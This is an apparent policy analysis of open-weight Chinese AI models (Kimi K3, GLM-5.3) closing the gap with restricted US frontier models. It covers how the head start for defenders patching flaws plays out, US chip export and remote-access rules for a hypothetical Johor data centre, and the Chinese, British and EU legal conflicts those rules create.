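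The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain this weakness. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Fable. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have had few examples of such attacks to learn from. If this is right, the filters limited K3's abilities as well as what Fable's users could do.

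Epoch AI's figure predates K3.1 Pro, so it may already be out of date. In Moonshot's results, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100.

The true gap may be wider than three months. *On Kimi K3*, a July blog post by thezvi, put the model about six months behind and argued that benchmarks may overstate its abilities. Raschka's method also leaves out models that companies keep private or offer only to selected partners. If the government delays the public release of a closed model, the measured gap therefore shrinks even though no open model has improved.

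### The debate in Washington

K3 gave opponents of AI regulation a new argument. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said it showed that the United States should not slow its developers with excessive rules, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought open models like K3 might make the government question its pre-release reviews of American models.

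The known delays are short compared with the gap. The government's request delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by less than two weeks, while K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure when its weights were released. A review lasting several months would be harder to defend.

Some politicians want to restrict the Chinese models instead. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban imports of AI technology from China, which could have made it illegal to download a Chinese model. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against individuals, since anyone who has the file can pass it on, and it would not bind a hacker in another country. A ban on hosting the models would be easier to enforce, because the US government can inspect American cloud companies. It could keep Chinese models out of many American businesses, but it would not affect private copies abroad.

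Another option is to extend the federal framework for testing new models to open models, which it reportedly exempts. This could work for American developers such as Amazon, as long as the tests came before release. Chinese developers would have little reason to take part, though they sometimes delay releases on their own. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

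As of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have adopted a general ban or compulsory testing. CAISI tests Chinese open models, but Americans can still download them, and Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its servers.

The government has done more to slow the development of the next Chinese models, by restricting the chips used to train them. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The article also describes American companies' stronger defences against distillation, and gives an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. It is too early to tell whether that will happen, and neither measure affects the models already released.

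### What are a few months worth?

One could conclude from these figures that restricting closed models achieves little. Anthropic and OpenAI can vet every user of their best hacking models, but within months a criminal can download a similar model and run it without filters or monitoring. The vetting also excludes honest researchers.

The other reading is that a gap of a few months is very useful if defenders get the stronger model first. AISI calls this gap "preparation time", and Project Glasswing follows the same logic. But finding a flaw only protects users once someone has fixed it and they have installed the update.

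The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly that happens. Suppose defenders find 10,000 flaws on the first day, and an open model that can find the same flaws appears three or six months later. If a constant share of the remaining flaws disappears each month, these are the numbers left for attackers:

| Time needed to fix half the flaws | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months |
|---|---|---|
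| 1 month | 1,250 | 156 |
| 3 months | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 12 months | 8,409 | 7,071 |

The extra three months remove almost 90 percent of the flaws that would otherwise remain if repairs are fast, but only 16 percent if repairs are slow. The second reading is therefore more convincing for web browsers, which usually update automatically, than for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years.

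Security fixes can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox fixes to write working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who use the head start to publish thousands of fixes also need to get the updates to users quickly.

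Researchers could help settle the dispute by taking the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April 2026, waiting for an open model with similar abilities, and counting how many of those flaws it could still exploit in software that people were using. The head start would have worked if few remained, but if most did, the restrictions would have delayed attacks without making the software much safer. Records of real attacks would also help, particularly if investigators could tell whether attackers had used an open model. With a lag of six to seven months, open models would reach Mythos Preview's level in October or November, so researchers may be able to run the test soon. However, AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match a jump as large as Mythos Preview's.

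The case for a head start is weaker in biology, where no software update can protect people from a new pathogen. Vaccines and better detection would help, but they usually take longer than a few months to develop and distribute. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 80.6 percent on BioMysteryBench, a test of biology research problems, and that the best closed model it compared scored 81.9 percent. The test does not measure the ability to make a weapon, but the closeness of the scores gives little reason to expect open models to take long to catch up.

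## One data centre under several governments' laws

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the machines that run it are subject to the laws of the country they are in. If the chips are American and the customers Chinese, the US and Chinese governments have demands too.

Suppose a Malaysian company has a data centre in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore. It owns 3,000 H200s, which it bought through a trader in Singapore, and rents 1,000 of them to a subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Those 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, above the US remote-access rule's limit of 12 million. In December 2026 the Johor company faces these demands:

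| Government | What it wants | What it can do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A licence by 17 February 2027 for the existing Shanghai contract, a licence for each new shipment of advanced chips, and answers about who owns the customers | Restrict future chip supplies or put the company on the Entity List |
| Malaysia | Compliance with the US rule (as advice), permits for re-exporting American AI chips and, under a planned law, disclosure of chip imports and power use | Prosecute illegal exports; the new law's penalties are unknown |
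| Singapore | True statements about servers bought or shipped through Singapore | Prosecute fraud, with up to 20 years in prison |
| China | No help in carrying out foreign restrictions on Chinese companies | Allow the Shanghai company to sue in a Chinese court |

The American demands are the hardest to meet. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that an operator's existing contracts may not give it the right to the information it needs. The briefing also says the rule is unclear about whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to separate Chinese customers. If it does not have to, the Johor company could rent 500 chips each to two unrelated Chinese firms without a licence for either.

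### What Singapore and Malaysia will enforce

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It expects companies to take those controls into account and prosecutes those that use fraud to evade them. A trader who truthfully reports that servers are going to Johor, where a Chinese company will rent them, may break American law without breaking Singapore's. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud in buying servers.

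The November rule has led Singapore to offer more help. On 24 November, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore and the United States were working out "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). This would let Singapore cooperate without adopting the American rule as its own law. The mechanism's effect would depend largely on whether companies could refuse to take part. US officials' inspection of Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025 was voluntary.

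Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the US rule on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that after the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them.

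Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the chip disclosure requirement will cover only chips under US export controls, and that the government expects to introduce a data centre bill in 2027. The American deadline in February may well pass before the bill becomes law.

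Comparing a data centre's chip count with its power use could expose crude smuggling. By Sastry and colleagues' figures for the similar H100, the Johor company's 3,000 chips should draw up to about 3.75 megawatts before cooling. If the building used almost no power, the chips would probably be somewhere else. But sending 150 chips to China would reduce power use by only 5 percent, and a week of lighter use could do the same. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites Tom's Hardware's view that nobody can work out the number of chips from power use alone.

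The government also cannot tell from power use whether a tenant comes from Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai. It needs customer records for that, and the trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. An analyst at MBSB Research told The Star that operators had never been required to disclose such details, and that most were bound by confidentiality agreements. Colocation companies, which supply a building and power for other firms' machines, may not know who the final users are.

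### Lighter duties for American cloud companies

If Microsoft wanted 1,000 chips for a building next door to the Johor company, its supplier could ship them without the country licence and file a monthly report. The Johor company's supplier would need a licence for the same chips. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, expects new projects to face months of delay, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*. He said lenders wait if a borrower cannot tell them when the chips will arrive.

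The difference is probably due to jurisdiction. Commerce can demand records from Microsoft's headquarters and fine the parent company, but it has power over the Johor company mainly through its suppliers. That is a sensible reason to worry less about smuggling from American-owned sites. The exemption does not cover renting, so Microsoft would need the same licence as the Johor company to serve the Shanghai customer.

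The exemption still gives American companies a large commercial advantage. A Malaysian bank that needs computing power soon may rent it from an American cloud company because a local operator cannot promise a delivery date. Hendrichs thinks the rule will hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, while firms that rent from American clouds will be affected less.

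The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* warns that this two-tier system could push the region towards Chinese suppliers, although Washington wants it to use American technology. Investors seem to have seen the same possibility. The day after the announcement, YTL Power, a Malaysian partner of Nvidia, lost almost 10 percent of its value, while the Chinese chipmaker SMIC gained 7 percent, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

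### How Washington can reach a foreign operator

Washington's strongest leverage over the Johor company is that the company will probably want more chips. Nvidia can also add conditions. The Vanguard USA cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business. If that share applied to all the Johor company's chips, it would be 1,470 chips, or 23 million TPP, so the company could comply with Nvidia's limit and still exceed the government's limit.

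This hold is weak in the short term. The Johor company would lose about 14 of its 3,000 chips a year at the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald reported for an American supercomputing centre, so it could finish a five-year contract without buying any more. It would suffer later, when customers wanted newer hardware.

The Entity List puts pressure on a named company because Commerce will usually refuse licences to supply it, but listing a company can be slow. Global News reports that Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Commerce listed the company only on 23 November 2026, in its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). President Trump said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the listing to avoid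 a "blowup" with China.

The listing's effect is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that it would hardly affect Megaspeed's purchases, because Commerce had left out a designation that extends the restriction to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips. That is persuasive for the most powerful chips, but a list of names still does little against a newly created shell company.

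Washington can also punish a country that tolerates evasion. The Bureau of Industry and Security mentions import restrictions and a lower status under US export rules. The threat gives Malaysia a strong reason to supervise its data centres, but punishing the whole country is a very blunt response to one operator's misconduct. Import restrictions could hurt a Malaysian furniture maker that has never bought an AI chip. Washington would also need to show that Malaysia had tolerated the evasion. Johari said in November that he had received no evidence of data centre tenants re-exporting chips in violation of US rules, and that "we cannot simply accuse".

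The remaining option is help from foreign police, which worked badly in the Megaspeed case. Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025. Companies had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. The police suspected that the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. To find out, they needed records from other countries, including those of the American server maker Super Micro.

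Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says Super Micro gave limited cooperation. Singapore asked US authorities for help on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September, but received little help. Singapore's police had meanwhile taken the passport of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to establish an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport after eight months, and she left the same day with a warning and a ban on returning.

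Super Micro disputes this account, saying that it responded to all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?*. The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports that the FBI did not respond to questions about the complaint, and that the Justice Department pointed to its March announcement of charges against Super Micro's co-founder and two other men. Singapore lost its chance to keep a central figure in the country while the United States held information that Singapore had requested. American investigators may have withheld it to protect the case against the three men, though they have not said so.

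Police elsewhere in the region may have no offence to investigate. CNA cites Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher in Singapore, who notes that Thailand has not fully implemented its export-control framework and Indonesia has no dedicated law. Someone could send chips on from Indonesia without clear legal consequences there.

### China's counter-sanctions law

Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to conduct in another. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

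The complaint has some merit in the Johor example, because neither the operator nor its tenant is American. The US Commerce Department can reply that it is setting conditions on an American product, but that argument is less convincing for chips the company bought before the rule existed. China has made a similar claim. In October 2025 it announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, then suspended the requirement the following month.

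Three Chinese laws could affect the Johor company:

- Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) forbids any organisation to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue for damages.
- The commerce ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 deal with foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries (Article 2). The ministry can prohibit compliance with such a law (Article 7), and a Chinese company can then sue someone who complies (Article 9).
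- Article 36 of the Data Security Law (2021) forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

If Commerce refused a licence and the Johor company ended the contract, the Shanghai company could sue under Article 12, but it would have to persuade the court that an export control counts as a discriminatory restriction. An operator with a Beijing office or Chinese suppliers would worry much more about a judgment than one with no assets in China.

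Article 36 could cause trouble earlier if the Shanghai company refuses to send ownership records to Johor on the grounds that they would end up with the US government. Without those records, the Johor company might not get its next shipment of chips. The conflict is less direct if the operator can get the records from a public register outside China.

### Allied governments and the Mythos models

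The June 2026 order put friendly governments in a similar position to the Johor company's customers, since they depended on a service that the US government could stop. The shutdown interrupted the British AI Security Institute's tests. Access to Mythos 5 returned at first only for organisations in the United States, so a power company in an allied country could not use the model to look for flaws in its own systems, however well it had vetted its staff.

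Britain's institute was soon testing Mythos 5 again. A government can learn what a model can do by testing it, but that access does not help the country's hospitals and banks find their own vulnerabilities. President Macron sought more independence for France by proposing to pool computing power with other countries. After the November rule, Singapore sought "trusted access" to American chips for companies based there. Under that arrangement, Singapore would still depend on the United States, but on more predictable terms.

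An open-weight model would protect a country against another sudden shutdown. But a research institute in Singapore would need an American licence to import even the 16 H200s that can run Kimi K3, because the rule for the five listed countries has no minimum. A company that uses a Chinese model may also lose customers. Cynthia Lee of the software firm Delinea, quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), expected more scrutiny of whether Asia-Pacific companies selling to the United States use non-American models.

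### Nationality checks and discrimination law

The remote-access rule depends on where companies have their headquarters and who controls them. According to A&O Shearman, the ownership check is for persons "located or headquartered" in the restricted countries. A Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a company there does not meet that description just because of her citizenship. A cautious operator might turn her away anyway, though the rule does not require it and local discrimination law may forbid it.

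The June order was different because it depended on each person's citizenship and immigration status. A rule of this type conflicts most clearly with British law. Section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in the definition of race, and section 29 forbids businesses to discriminate when they provide services. If an American licence let a London software company offer a model to British citizens but not to Chinese citizens living in Britain, refusing those Chinese citizens would be direct discrimination under section 13, which allows no general justification for race discrimination. Schedule 23 permits nationality discrimination that British law or ministers require, but it has no exception for American orders.

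EU law leaves more room to restrict access by nationality. Article 3(2) of the Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC) excludes differences of treatment based on nationality from the directive's scope. Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU does forbid nationality discrimination, but courts have applied it to protect EU citizens. A licence that admitted Germans and excluded Poles would therefore be a bigger legal problem than one that excluded Chinese citizens. The AI Diffusion Rule treated some EU countries differently from others, though for chips and not for individual users.

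Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code forbids American employers from discriminating against citizens, refugees and most permanent residents on the basis of citizenship when hiring or firing, unless another law requires it. An export order can qualify as such a law, but only for the people it covers. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents for its export checks.

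US arms-export regulations offer a partial solution. Since 2011, section 126.18 has let approved foreign companies give some staff access after screening them for close ties to restricted countries, instead of relying on nationality alone. A model developer could accept similar screening by an employer in London or Seoul. This screening would not work for people who use a model privately.

### Identity documents and EU data protection law

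A developer may have to collect documents from everyone to find the few users an order bars. In Europe, Article 5(1)(c) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the processing of personal data to what is necessary for its purpose. A developer that needs only a yes or no about nationality would struggle to justify keeping millions of passport scans. The selective credentials described earlier would reduce this problem.

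The developer also needs a legal basis for the check. A legal obligation is one basis, but under Article 6(3) it must come from EU law or the law of an EU member state, so an American order does not qualify. The developer would probably rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which it would have to weigh against the user's rights. Matching a selfie to an ID photo can involve biometric data, which Article 9 protects more strictly. The developer may then need the user's explicit consent, and the validity of that consent is doubtful if the only alternative is losing the service.

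Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a US government demand for personal data in the records is normally enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, even if it is valid under US law. The developer can still transfer the data if it has other grounds under the GDPR.

These provisions make mass ID collection difficult but do not rule out customer checks. Checking the owners of a few companies that rent thousands of chips is much easier to defend than checking everyone who uses a chatbot, which favours the November rule over the June order.

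### Recognising each other's checks

Under mutual recognition, Singapore would check an operator's customers to an agreed standard, and the US Commerce Department would accept the result. Fewer ownership records would have to leave Singapore, which would ease the conflicts with privacy law. Under a 2014 customs agreement, the two governments already recognise each other's vetting of trusted traders.

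Nobody appears to have tried it for AI computing. The closest arrangement is with the United Arab Emirates, but there the US government approves the companies itself. On 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the United States wanted Singapore to shape a standard for trusted AI data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. He did not announce what the standard would contain.

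Such a standard would need both a common form and quick warnings from Washington. A shell company's real owner may appear only in American intelligence reports, so Singapore could follow every agreed step and still approve the company. Washington's response in the Megaspeed case is a poor precedent for sharing such warnings quickly.

Shared reporting would make it harder for a Chinese company to stay below the threshold by splitting its rentals between operators. If it rented chips in Johor, Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta, Malaysia's planned disclosures would cover only those in Johor, but a regional register could reveal the total. Financial regulators already exchange information about suspicious payments through the Egmont Group, a network of more than 160 national agencies. Operators would want strict confidentiality, and governments that also welcome Chinese investment might hesitate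 to give the US government a list of Chinese tenants.

Common technical standards are easier to agree on because governments can adopt them without settling who may use a chip. Nvidia's location service, compulsory for some overseas cloud companies since November, could give several governments the same evidence about where chips are. But as Helberg put it, "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question." A standard format for customer records would help identify who uses the chip only if governments also agreed on what counts as Chinese control and who must verify it.

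Singapore will chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027 and could use that position to propose a regional register. It could start with Malaysia, since both countries already have export-control laws and an interest in convincing the US government that their data centres are safe to supply.
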